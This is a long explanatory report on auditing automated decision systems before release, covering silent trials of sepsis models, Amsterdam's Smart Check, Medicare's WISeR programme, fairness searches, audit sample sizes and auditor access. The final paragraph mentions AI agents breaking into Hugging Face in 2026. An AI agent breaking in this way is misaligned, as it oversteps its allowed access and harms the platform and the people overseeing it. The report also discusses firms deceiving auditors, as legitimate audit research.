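If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Even at MetroHealth, which had the highest AUC, four out of five flagged patients did not develop sepsis, because the condition is rare among people who come to a hospital.

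The last row affects how to interpret the 60% figure. The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, because the model's scores are unreliable then if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining 70% of cases means catching only about 42% of all cases.

Despite published criticism, more than 100 organisations still used the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, while 95 used the new one. Some of those using the original may have tested it on their own patients and found that it worked adequately. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the original did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A lender that buys a credit model also can't be sure that the vendor's results apply to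 its own applicants.

In the four-system study, staff were already receiving the new model's alerts. An alert can lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers' definition of sepsis counted those orders as signs of infection, so the alerts could help make the model's predictions come true. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch to the new model, so the effect was probably small. Ideally, Wong and colleagues would have tested both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts and could not turn them off.

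### How a silent trial works

In a silent trial, the system processes live cases and stores its outputs where the staff making decisions cannot see them. The staff decide as usual, and examiners later compare the outputs with what happened. A silent trial uses the organisation's actual data feeds, with their late results and missing fields, unlike a replay or a test with simulated inputs.

A silent trial at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children stopped a faulty model from reaching doctors. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, which uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-out past images. When the researchers ran it silently on 523 kidneys between August and December 2020, the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model flagged every kidney at the chosen cut-off.

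The main cause of the low AUC was the file format. The training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and saving the new images as JPEGs before the model read them raised the AUC to 0.85. The researchers had first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data, but adding the child's age and the side of the affected kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51.

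The standard evaluation couldn't have found this fault, because the training and test images had gone through the same processing. The researchers had used the first trial to find the solution, so they tested the retrained model in a second trial on new patients. The AUC was 0.91 or 0.92, depending on whether the model used age and side. An insurer could have a similar problem if it trained a model on typed records and then received scanned faxes.

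Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, ran Epic's second sepsis model silently from March to August 2024, before considering it for clinical use. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) analyses 198,494 visits. The number of patients counted as having sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 across three established definitions, and the model's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. An examiner who chose the definition after seeing the results could make the model look better or worse.

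Under the definition used to train the model, a balanced cut-off would have flagged 21% of visits and caught 82% of cases, and 11% of the flagged patients would have had sepsis. The median warning time was 3.4 hours. But the model was less useful for finding patients whom doctors did not yet suspect of having sepsis. Its AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis.

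### What to compare, and for how long

Examiners should compare the live inputs with the training data as well as checking the outputs. *From prediction to practice* describes a silent trial of a model that predicted which patients would miss MRI appointments. The model's AUC was 0.65 on past data and 0.61 in the trial, which covered 5,882 appointments over 13 months. The model's most useful predictor was the lack of a recorded reason for the appointment. No reason was recorded for 13% to 15% of appointments in most of the training years, but that share later fell to 5% or 6%.

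A lender can make the same comparison within weeks, but it may wait years to learn who repays. A silent trial also does not solve the selective labels problem, because loan officers still decide who gets a loan. An insurer is better placed, because independent doctors can promptly review cases where the model and the staff disagree.

Published silent trials vary in length. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a three-month trial on 884 clinical notes, in which the system's severity grades matched human review for 62% of the notes. A trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran for six months and covered 1,052 admissions, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*.

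The right length for a silent trial depends on how often the outcome occurs and on the size of the smallest group the examiner wants to check. Suppose a hospital sees 400 patients a day, 3% of them develop sepsis, and a model catches about 80% of those cases. Estimating that 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 cases, or three weeks of data. If the examiner wants the same precision for a group that makes up a tenth of patients, the trial has to last about seven months. Seasonal changes are another reason to run it longer.

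Local validation, silent trials and pilots have no agreed standard. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on medical AI after the development stage and found only 18 studies that met their criteria. Strong results on past data often did not persist in later tests. They also cite a 2026 review of silent trials by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found inconsistent terminology and reporting and no formal guidance for healthcare. An auditor told that a vendor "ran a silent trial" should therefore ask when it ran, how many cases it included, who could see the outputs and whether anyone changed the model during the trial.

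A silent trial cannot cause a wrongful denial, but it still uses people's records, and examiners may notice that a patient might have untreated sepsis or that an insurer's staff have wrongly refused a treatment. They should decide before the trial when to tell staff about such cases. Passing on every alert would end the silent trial, and when only 11% of alerts are right, it would also waste doctors' time. A better rule is to have a clinician outside the study promptly check the most serious cases and contact the staff if necessary.

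### How staff respond

A silent trial cannot measure how staff use a system's outputs, because they never see them. Let e be the share of cases in which the model wrongly recommends denial, and a the chance that staff accept such a recommendation. Let g be the share in which it correctly recommends approval, and o the chance that staff overrule it and deny anyway. Then

wrongful denials as a share of all cases = e × a + g × o.

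A silent trial can estimate e and g but not a or o. In the earlier insurance example, the model wrongly recommended denial for 1.35% of requests. If staff accept half of those recommendations, they wrongly deny 0.68% of requests. If the model also correctly recommends approval for 85% of requests and staff overrule 1% of those recommendations, they wrongly deny another 0.85%, so the overrides would cause more wrongful denials than the model's errors.

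High agreement between staff and a model can mean that staff rely on the model appropriately or that they rely on it too much, as *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out. The best evidence of a model's effect comes from comparing decisions and outcomes with and without it, ideally in a randomised trial. Such evidence is rare. Only three of the 1,357 AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration have been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026).

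Some of the best research on overrides concerns bail. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score and made release without cash bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could override the default if they recorded a reason. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that racial disparities in bail decisions grew after the law took effect. Judges in counties with larger White populations became more lenient than judges elsewhere, and judges were more likely to override the default for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar White defendants. Testing the score alone could not have revealed either pattern.

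Overrides can also make decisions less accurate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. They used statistical methods to deal with selective labels. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm lacked.

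*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found less reason to prefer the algorithm. It analysed a randomised trial in which judges saw a risk assessment in some cases and not in others. The algorithm's recommendations did not make the judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate, and the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judges. The two studies used different courts, algorithms and measures, so they don't settle whether people should overrule algorithms, and a lender or insurer would have to test its own staff.

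Raji and colleagues recommend measuring a system's effect on decisions separately from the effect of those decisions on outcomes. If a sepsis alert doesn't reduce deaths, for example, nurses may be ignoring it, or responding quickly with a treatment that doesn't help. Changing the alert could address the first problem but not the second.

Once staff act on a system's output, its measured accuracy also becomes harder to interpret. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra care. If treatment prompted by the alerts protects half of those 40, only 20 deteriorate, and the share of alerts that appear correct falls from 40% to 20%. Retraining the model on those records could make it worse. El Arab and colleagues describe a 2025 study that found this kind of effect.

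### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the model used 15 pieces of information and was trained on historical data. An employee checked the applications it flagged. The city also analysed the model for bias on characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality.

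When testing revealed bias, the city revised the model by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. To see how a common version of this method works, suppose a city investigated 600 applicants from group A and found problems in 180 cases (30%), and investigated 400 from group B and found problems in 220 (55%). The overall rate is 40%. Investigators may have been more suspicious of group B, so the city does not want the model to learn the difference.

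| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, problem found | 180 | 1.33 | 240 |
| Group A, no problem | 420 | 0.86 | 360 |
| Group B, problem found | 220 | 0.73 | 160 |
| Group B, no problem | 180 | 1.33 | 240 |

After reweighting, both groups have a 40% problem rate, but the weights can create a new imbalance. If 120 of the 180 problem cases in group A involved women, those cases would count as 160, and the model might learn to flag women more often. Balancing the data also does not guarantee balanced predictions on new applications.

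Amsterdam then piloted Smart Check on live applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to a Rainforest Journalism Fund summary of an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city had also found that the system was not effective. The pilot results don't prove that reweighting caused the bias against women, since the pilot's applicants may have differed from those in the training data.

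The pilot prevented a wider release, but only by exposing real applicants to a system that might wrongly flag them for investigation. A silent trial could have measured the gap in who got flagged without that risk. It would have been less useful for checking whether the flags were correct, because the city would have investigated only the applicants its staff suspected. To learn more, the city could have investigated a small random sample of all applications, though this would have burdened people whom nobody suspected.

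Amsterdam's experience is a reason to be cautious when a developer claims to have removed bias. Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of medical algorithms published up to November 2022. Most of the studies reported that their methods worked, but none had tested its method in a real clinical setting.

### Medicare's WISeR programme

The US government is running a much larger test in traditional Medicare, its health insurance for older people. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, began in six states in January 2026 and will run until the end of 2031. Private companies use AI and human clinicians to review services such as skin substitutes, nerve-stimulator implants and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. The programme excludes emergency care and services that would be dangerous to delay.

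Bair (2026) explains in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* that doctors can request approval in advance or provide the service first and have the claim reviewed before payment. Licensed clinicians must make any recommendation not to pay. This rule addresses one of the main complaints in the insurer lawsuits, but software can still influence the result by selecting which files get extra scrutiny or flagging a document as missing.

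The companies receive a percentage of the savings from reducing wasteful or inappropriate care. If its share were 10%, a company would earn $1,000 for preventing a $10,000 procedure, so it would have a financial reason to classify doubtful cases as waste. Medicare adjusts the payments according to three groups of measures.

| Category | What Medicare measures | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Refusals and successful appeals | Wrong refusals that nobody appeals |
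| Experience | Speed and clarity of explanations | Explanations that are clear but wrong |
| Clinical outcomes | Use of other services and signs of continuing urgent need | Pain, mobility and quality of life |

Bair argues that the programme should also track how long doctors wait for payment. A practice that often waits months might stop offering a service or ask patients for deposits. Access would then decline even if the refusal rate stayed the same.

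WISeR will make it hard to isolate the effect of AI because it introduces AI and a new approval requirement together. Suppose knee arthroscopies fall by 30% in the six states and by 10% elsewhere. The programme might explain the extra 20 percentage points, but the comparison wouldn't show whether human reviewers alone would have had the same effect, or whether the operations that weren't done would have been wasteful. Comparing reviewers with and without the tool, as suggested earlier for insurers, would help answer both questions.

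Bair also proposes that every refusal list the exact coverage rule, the part the patient did not meet, any missing documents and the evidence that would be acceptable. A clinician would have to confirm each refusal. Patients could use these records to appeal, and an auditor could use them to check whether one reason for refusal mainly affects a particular group. The companies would also have to disclose whether their AI extracts documents, sorts requests or recommends decisions.

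### Live tests under a regulator's supervision

Regulators can supervise a limited release while the system is still easy to change. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees banks and insurers, launched AI Live Testing in 2025. Firms with a system that is nearly ready for use can test it in live conditions with help from the regulator and its technical partner. The first group of firms included NatWest, Monzo and Santander.

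Supervision gives the regulator early information about problems that a firm might otherwise keep to itself. But firms volunteer for the programme, so those with the weakest controls are probably the least likely to take part. A regulator that has helped a firm design its tests may also find it harder to criticise the system later. It would help if the regulator published the tests that systems failed as well as those they passed, without necessarily naming the firms.

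The European Union's AI Act sets conditions for testing high-risk systems in the real world before release. The developer must submit a plan to the authorities and obtain approval, and the test can normally last no more than six months, with one possible six-month extension. Participants generally have to give informed consent and can withdraw without penalty. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs, which is easier for a loan refusal than for a decision that has left a patient untreated for several weeks.

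### Protecting people in a pilot

Consent to a pilot gives limited protection to people who urgently need a loan or a treatment, because they may feel unable to refuse if they think refusing will delay the decision. Voluntary participation can also distort the results. People with weak or unusual applications may be more likely to decline, and they are the people whose treatment by the system the examiner most needs to observe. An organisation should at least tell people about the pilot and let them request the ordinary process at any point without losing their place in the queue.

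It is also important to limit how many people are exposed, but a pilot that is too small may harm people without revealing anything. Suppose an insurer's staff wrongly deny 1.2% of requests, and a new tool would double that to 2.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, a pilot needs about 1,900 requests handled with the tool and 1,900 without it. It would produce about 23 extra wrongful denials. Using the tool for all 200,000 of the insurer's annual requests without a pilot would produce about 2,400 extra each year.

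The insurer could avoid most of the 23 by delaying the denial letters. Staff would make decisions as usual, and independent doctors would review every denial before the insurer sent it. If staff denied 9% of requests, the doctors would read about 340 files across both groups, which would take 57 hours at ten minutes each. The review would measure staff decisions as well as the model's recommendations, though staff might be more careful if they knew about it. Patients would wait longer for an answer, so urgent requests should skip the pilot.

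Another option is to let the system approve requests but not deny them. Any case it would refuse goes to a reviewer who does not see its recommendation. An insurer risks paying for some unnecessary treatment, and a lender risks some bad loans, but the system's mistaken refusals leave no applicant worse off. Lenders also gain repayment data on people they would previously have turned away. This design provides little evidence of how staff would treat the system's refusals, so the organisation would need a further test before using the system to deny anyone.

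The organisation should decide in advance what would end the pilot, such as a certain number of confirmed wrongful denials or a gap between groups that exceeds a set limit. If it ends the pilot because the system treated people wrongly, it should also reopen the cases already decided, since many of the people affected will never appeal.

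## Audit procedures proposed for use before release

Replays, silent trials and pilots measure how a decision system performs, but somebody has to decide which harms to look for, what result is good enough and who can stop the release. Researchers, auditors and banks have proposed procedures for making these decisions. Some begin before anyone builds a model, when a bad idea is still easy to drop.

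### Comparing required with achievable performance

Some decision systems fail because no model could do the job well enough with the available data. Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, propose checking for this problem before development starts. They studied 774 uses of AI, including 261 that had caused harm, and turned the common causes into seven three-by-three grids for teams to use.

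1. It estimates how well the system must perform to be useful and avoid harm.
2. It estimates how well a model could realistically perform, given the quality of the data and any important facts the data leave out.
3. It considers likely differences between groups and the cost of errors, including how easily someone could notice and correct a mistake.
4. If the system needs to perform better than a model realistically could, the team changes the idea or drops it.

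The team needs only a description of the proposed system and its data to judge whether to build the system.

Saxena and colleagues compare two fraud-detection products from Thomson Reuters. CLEAR helps banks and retailers freeze suspicious transactions until an employee checks them. Fraud Detect assesses applications for public benefits, using sources such as government records, credit reports and social media. Its data are less reliable than CLEAR's, and a mistake can leave someone without an income. The researchers report that Fraud Detect left about 600,000 people in California without essential services.

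A rough calculation can reveal this kind of mismatch. Suppose 2% of 100,000 benefit applications are fraudulent, and a model flags 90% of the fraudulent ones and 5% of the honest ones. It flags 1,800 fraudulent applicants and 4,900 honest ones, so 73% of the people it flags are honest. To bring that share down to 10%, the model would have to flag no more than about 0.2% of honest applicants. If nobody has come close to that rate with similar data, the agency shouldn't build a system that denies benefits automatically, though it might use the model to choose which files an employee reads first.

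The main weakness is that the grids have no numerical thresholds, so an enthusiastic team can rate its own idea as low-risk. The researchers also tried the method on six systems whose results they already knew, which is much easier than predicting a failure. They left out deliberate misuse and privacy violations.

### Asking who could be harmed

In *Dealing with High Impact AI*, O'Neil (2023), a mathematician who founded an algorithm-auditing company, described the ethical matrix to a US Senate forum. The matrix starts with the question "For whom could this fail?" The auditor first specifies who will use the system, on whom and for what decision. The auditor then asks each group of people affected how the system could help or harm them, measures those concerns and decides which are most urgent. For prior authorization, part of the matrix might look like this.

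| Who is affected | Concern | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Losing or waiting for treatment | Wrongful denials and days until a decision |
| Doctors' offices | Repeated requests for records | Staff hours per request |
| The insurer's reviewers | Pressure to accept the software's recommendation | How many deliberately planted errors they catch |
| The insurer | Paying for unnecessary treatment | Approvals that did not meet the criteria |

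An accuracy test would cover parts of the first and last rows and miss the rest. The procedure produces a ranked list of harms, each with a measure and a limit. O'Neil compares these measures and limits to the dials in a cockpit, with "redlines" that mark when the operator should act after release.

O'Neil also recommends stating each fairness limit in ordinary language. In her hypothetical example for student loans, average interest rates must differ by less than one percentage point between racial groups, after accounting for credit scores. An applicant can understand this limit and see that it allows an average gap of up to about $300 in first-year interest on a $30,000 loan. Adjusting for credit scores also excludes any part of the gap that comes from differences in those scores.

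The matrix depends heavily on whom the auditor talks to. Earnest's applicants, for example, probably didn't know that the lender used their school's default rate, so they could not have raised it. The matrix also has no rule for settling conflicts, such as patients wanting faster answers while reviewers want more time.

### An end-to-end audit inside the company

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a five-stage audit that a company's own staff carry out during development.

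| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the product's purpose and the principles it should meet | Ethical review and social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Identify who built each part, interview them and start listing possible failures | Map of the people and systems involved |
| Artifact collection | Check that the developers' records are complete | Checklist, with descriptions of the data and model |
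| Testing | Try to make the system fail, starting with the most serious risks | Test results and a chart of each risk's likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the original principles | Plan for fixing problems, development history and final report |

The company supplies the product plan, its stated principles and its development records. Interviews can reveal problems that tests miss, because engineers' decisions may each be sensible alone but cause harm together. Knight Capital moved a counter in 2005 and reused an old signal in 2012, and either change might have been harmless without the other.

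*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* applies the procedure to two imaginary products. A photo booth that detects smiles could go ahead after changes such as more varied training data. A tool that screens reports of child abuse could cause a family to be wrongly separated or a child to be left in danger, so the company might have to delay or cancel it.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* warns that internal audits can become reputation management, and the main weakness of its own procedure is this conflict of interest. The procedure also does not specify how close to equal the results for different groups must be. It gives the auditors no power to block a release, so a company could complete every document and launch the product anyway.

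### Independent validation at banks

At large US banks, a team separate from the developers validates credit models and can send them back. FinRegLab's April 2026 framework describes this process.

1. The developers choose a model and document their data, methods and decisions.
2. The validators check whether the data, the inputs and the predicted outcome suit the purpose. They also try to rebuild the model from the data, and may compare it with a simpler one.
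3. They test the model on a later period and alter its inputs to see whether small changes produce very different results.
4. Before use, the bank tests the installed software, and the validators review a plan for monitoring it.

The validators either approve the model or list problems that the developers must fix. Late findings can cause long delays, so many banks let validators comment during development, though validators may then find it harder to reject a design they helped to shape.

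Banks can use a similar approach to test the reasons they give for denials. Suppose the stated reason for a denial is "too many recent delinquencies". The tester replaces all the applicant's delinquency figures with those of a randomly chosen good applicant and runs the model again. If the reason was genuine, the score should improve and delinquencies should move down the list of reasons. A lender could use this test to catch the kind of inaccurate explanation that Massachusetts alleged in the Earnest case.

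The main weakness is that federal guidance on model validation is designed to protect the bank from financial loss and legal liability. A model that rejects thousands of creditworthy people may still be profitable. FinRegLab does not cover fair lending in depth because federal regulators are changing the rules.

At lenders, fair-lending teams usually check models for discrimination. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how these teams work. Many lenders first rate each model's risk, giving the highest ratings to models that directly affect customers. They then review the model's inputs, often sorting them into red (banned), yellow (needs more analysis) and green (clearly related to credit). They also review the riskiest models for disparate impact.

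Sorting inputs one at a time can miss proxies that work in combination, so a reviewer should also try to predict race from all the green inputs together.

### Measuring delay and appeal costs

A patient who wins an appeal may still have lost weeks of treatment, and the doctor's office may have spent hours on paperwork. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that an audit should count these burdens as part of a system's performance. Their "power test" has four steps.

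1. Identify who chose the system's objective, what alternatives they considered and what would happen without AI.
2. Find out who controls the data, model and contracts, and whether the organisation could switch suppliers.
3. Determine who receives the savings and who bears the errors, delays, paperwork and appeal costs.
4. Check that people can challenge a decision, reach a responsible human and get a timely correction.

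The auditor needs contracts and cost records as well as the model's results. The audit produces a public summary, with a confidential annex for genuine trade secrets.

An insurer's own figures can leave out work it shifts to others. Suppose a tool saves an insurer's staff ten minutes on each of 200,000 requests a year, or about 33,000 hours. If the tool also asks for additional records in 20% of cases, and answering takes a doctor's office an hour each time, the offices spend 40,000 hours. The insurer would report a large gain in efficiency even though the total amount of work had increased.

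Ragnedda and Ruiu do not specify how to measure these costs or how large they can be, so a well-written document can easily pass the test. They also anticipate the objection that auditors shouldn't decide public policy, and reply that choosing what a system should predict is already a policy choice. An auditor can at least count the hours and let a regulator or the insurer's board decide what to do about them.

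### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Training a model twice on the same data often produces two different models, because training includes random choices such as which records to use and in what order. The models can be equally accurate but approve different people. A lender can use this variation to search for a less discriminatory alternative.

1. Before training, choose the lowest acceptable accuracy and a measure of the gap between groups.
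2. Train many models, varying the random choices and perhaps the inputs.
3. Plot each model's accuracy against its gap, using applications that were not in its training data.
4. Discard any model that another one beats on one measure and at least matches on the other. The models that remain form the Pareto frontier.
5. From the models that are accurate enough, choose the one with the smallest gap and test it again on new applications.

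The lender needs its training data, each applicant's group or an estimate of it, and enough computing power to train models repeatedly. It ends up with one model and a record of the models it rejected.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 90.0% | 12 points |
| A | 90.1% | 9 points |
| B | 89.8% | 5 points |
| C | 89.5% | 8 points |
| D | 88.0% | 2 points |

Model A beats the current model on both measures, and B beats C, so the frontier consists of A, B and D. If the lender requires at least 89.7% accuracy, it should choose B. Over 10,000 applications, B would make about 20 more errors than the current model. If 2,000 of the applicants belong to the disadvantaged group and the gap narrows because more of them get loans, about 140 more of them would be approved.

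The final test on new applications is necessary because the small gap of the best of many models is probably partly due to luck. The lender also needs some evidence that the 140 people would repay.

#### When to stop searching

Lenders object that the search could go on forever. One financial services blog complained that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a stopping rule. If training another model costs c and the lender values a one-point reduction in the gap at b, it can stop when

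expected reduction from one more model ≤ c / b.

If training a model costs $500 and narrowing the gap by one point is worth $50,000, the lender stops when it expects the next model to narrow the gap by no more than 0.01 points. The lender can't know the expected reduction exactly, so the method calculates an upper limit that holds with high probability. In tests on public credit and housing data, the gain from each additional model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was extremely small after fewer than ten.

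These results make the cost objection fairly weak for ordinary credit models, which are cheap to train. But the rule only shows that more retraining of the same kind is unlikely to help, and a different input or type of model might help much more. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends searching across model types as well as within one, using mortgage lending as its example. In Earnest's case, dropping the school default rate might have helped more than retraining a model that still used it.

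The value a lender puts on reducing the gap, b, also matters. A lender that sets b low can justify stopping after two models, so an auditor should ask for that figure before the search begins. Black and colleagues found that lenders' searches vary widely in practice.

The search also depends on the choice of fairness measure. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, compared the profitability of loans across groups. Loans to Black borrowers and to men were less profitable, which suggests that the lender's algorithm favoured them. Adding race and gender to the risk model would correct its errors but violate fair-lending law, although a lender can still use race to measure the gap between groups.

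### What an auditor with few resources can conclude

Someone who challenges a large model in court usually can't afford to train a competing one. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes training only small models to estimate whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

Their method uses "loss", a measure of prediction error that also penalises misplaced confidence. Let Δ be the gap in average predictions between two groups, N the size of the model and D the number of training examples. Under certain assumptions, the lowest achievable loss is approximately

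loss = B(N, D) + h(Δ).

B falls as the model and its training data grow, while h depends on the gap and the population. A larger model therefore lowers the whole frontier without changing its shape.

Suppose an auditor finds that the best small models have a loss of 0.42 with a gap of 12 points and 0.43 with a gap of 6. If the formula predicts that models as large as the lender's would have a loss 0.05 lower, the best large models should have a loss of 0.37 with a gap of 12 points and 0.38 with a gap of 6. The lender's own model has a loss of 0.39 and a gap of 12 points. The auditor can conclude, without training a large model, that one with half the gap and a slightly lower loss should be possible.

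The auditor needs test data, a small sample of the training data, the size of the lender's model and the amount of data used to train it. The full formula has seven unknown constants, so Cen and colleagues suggest that as few as seven small models could be enough. That is a bare minimum, because seven constants can fit seven points almost perfectly even if the formula is wrong. In their experiments, the researchers used 100 settings with three training runs each.

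The method is presented as conservative because there may be better models than those the auditor found. That holds only if the extrapolation to larger models is right. The experiments used synthetic data and one measure of fairness, and several curves fitted the results well. A court might also insist on seeing an actual alternative model, but the estimate would still help a plaintiff argue for access to the lender's data. If the method finds no alternative, the auditor can't conclude that none exists.

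### How many cases an audit needs

If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 cases, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. An auditor who finds no failures in 3,000 representative cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. For n cases with no failures, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n.

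Each failure increases the number of cases needed to support the same conclusion.

| Failures found | Cases needed to support a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,750 |

An auditor has to choose the sample size in advance. Adding cases after each failure until the result looks acceptable gives a bad system extra chances to pass.

The overall result is weak evidence about small groups. If 2% of patients have a rare disease, a sample of 3,000 contains about 60 of them, and finding no failures among them supports only the claim that their failure rate is below about 1 in 20. To support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for each of five groups, the auditor needs 3,000 cases from each one, or 15,000 in total.

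A strict test will also reject some good systems. If the true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, a sample of 3,000 still has a 78% chance of containing at least one failure. The organisation can reduce this risk by testing more cases and allowing a few failures.

The arithmetic assumes that examiners recognise every failure. If they catch only 80%, the auditor needs 3,750 cases with no detected failures. It also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the system will handle. Three thousand requests from the same ten clinics may repeat the same few problems, and files the developer picked can't support any estimate of the failure rate. Deliberately difficult cases help find faults but can't show how common those faults are.

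### An audit plan for a prior-authorization system

The hypothetical insurer from earlier receives 200,000 requests a year and wants a language model to recommend approval or denial to staff, who make the decision. Its current process wrongly denies 1.2% of all requests. The insurer and an outside auditor agree on the following criteria before testing begins.

| Harm | Test | Result needed to pass |
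|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | Staff use the model to decide 10,000 recent requests again, and independent doctors read every denial | 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.5% of requests, which allows about 130 wrongful denials |
| Dangerous denials | The same test with 3,000 urgent requests | No wrongful denial that could have caused serious injury |
| Differences between groups | The first test, with at least 2,600 requests from each group | No group has a significantly higher rate of wrongful denial |
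| False reasons | Auditors add the record named as missing to 300 denied files and run them again | The stated reason disappears in at least 285 |
| Shifted costs | Fifty doctors' offices respond to sample requests for more records | No increase in paperwork time per request |

The limit in the first row is above the current 1.2% to allow for chance. A system as good as the current process would pass about 80% of the time, and one that wrongly denied 1.5% of requests would pass about 5% of the time. For the third row, 2,600 requests per group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a group with a rate of 2.2% and one with a rate of 1.2%.

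The auditor, not the insurer, draws the requests at random. The insurer restores each file to the state it was in when it arrived, and staff work under their usual targets and time limits. Patients have already received their decisions, so the test cannot delay anyone's treatment. Two doctors judge each denial separately, without seeing the model's recommendation, and a third settles disagreements.

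The auditor needs the files, the recommendations, the staff's decisions, the denial letters, records of past appeals and the targets that affect reviewers' pay. The auditor must also be able to run the exact version that the insurer plans to release, but does not need the model's weights for these tests.

Testing stops as soon as the doctors confirm one dangerous denial or there are too many wrongful denials for the system to pass. The insurer can fix the problem and try again, but only on new requests. The final report must list every attempt, because a system that has a 5% chance of passing by luck has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

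The plan names the chief medical officer as the person who can refuse release. That officer's pay can't depend on denials or savings, and the executive in charge of the product can't overrule the decision. The board can overrule it only in writing, and the auditor attaches the board's reasons to the report. If the system passes, the insurer runs a silent trial and then a pilot.

The cost would be modest for an insurer of this size. If each of three smaller groups needs 1,600 extra requests to reach 2,600, staff would decide 17,800 requests in total, which takes about 1,500 hours at five minutes each. If they denied 9%, two doctors would each judge about 1,600 files, which takes about 530 hours in total at ten minutes per file. At $60 an hour for staff and $200 for doctors, the total is about $200,000, or $1 for each request the insurer receives in a year. The auditor's fee and the smaller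 tests would add to this.

### The dispute over access and independence

Companies resist outside audits because of cost, privacy and trade secrets. The cost objection is strongest for small organisations. A credit union with 2,000 applications a year doesn't have 3,000 recent cases to test. It could share the cost of auditing a vendor's model with the vendor's other customers and then run a smaller check on its own applications.

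Cen and colleagues write that courts and defendants have been reluctant to share models and training data because they consider them proprietary. The concern has some basis. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that even ordinary customer access can let someone copy a model's abilities or extract its training data.

Goyal and colleagues tested how much access auditors need by training small neural networks to act as auditors. In one experiment, the auditors estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions. Seeing inside the model reduced the error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. With a reasonably large network as the auditor, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 4 to 10 points. The models were tiny and used invented data, but the finding is plausible because an auditor can measure this gap from the model's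 outputs. A lender can therefore allow a useful test of approval gaps without revealing its model's weights.

Access matters much more if the company might be dishonest. A company could show auditors a better system than the one it runs, as Volkswagen did in emissions tests. In a second experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final predictions detected this no better than chance, however much data they had. Access to the model's raw score and internal calculations raised the average AUC from 0.50 to about 0.69, so auditors still missed many false answers.

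An auditor of a lender or insurer can also compare the audited system with the one in use. The company would record a digital fingerprint of the approved version. After release, the auditor would choose real decisions at random and run the same files through that version. If the outputs differ, either the company has changed the system or the audit didn't reproduce it properly.

Privacy is easier to protect than trade secrecy. The auditor can work on the company's computers, see files without names and take away only totals. If estimating applicants' race requires surnames, the company can have a separate team do it before removing the names. For trade secrets, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or redacted version. The company could correct factual errors but not influence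 the conclusions.

Auditors who are given greater access can lose some independence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

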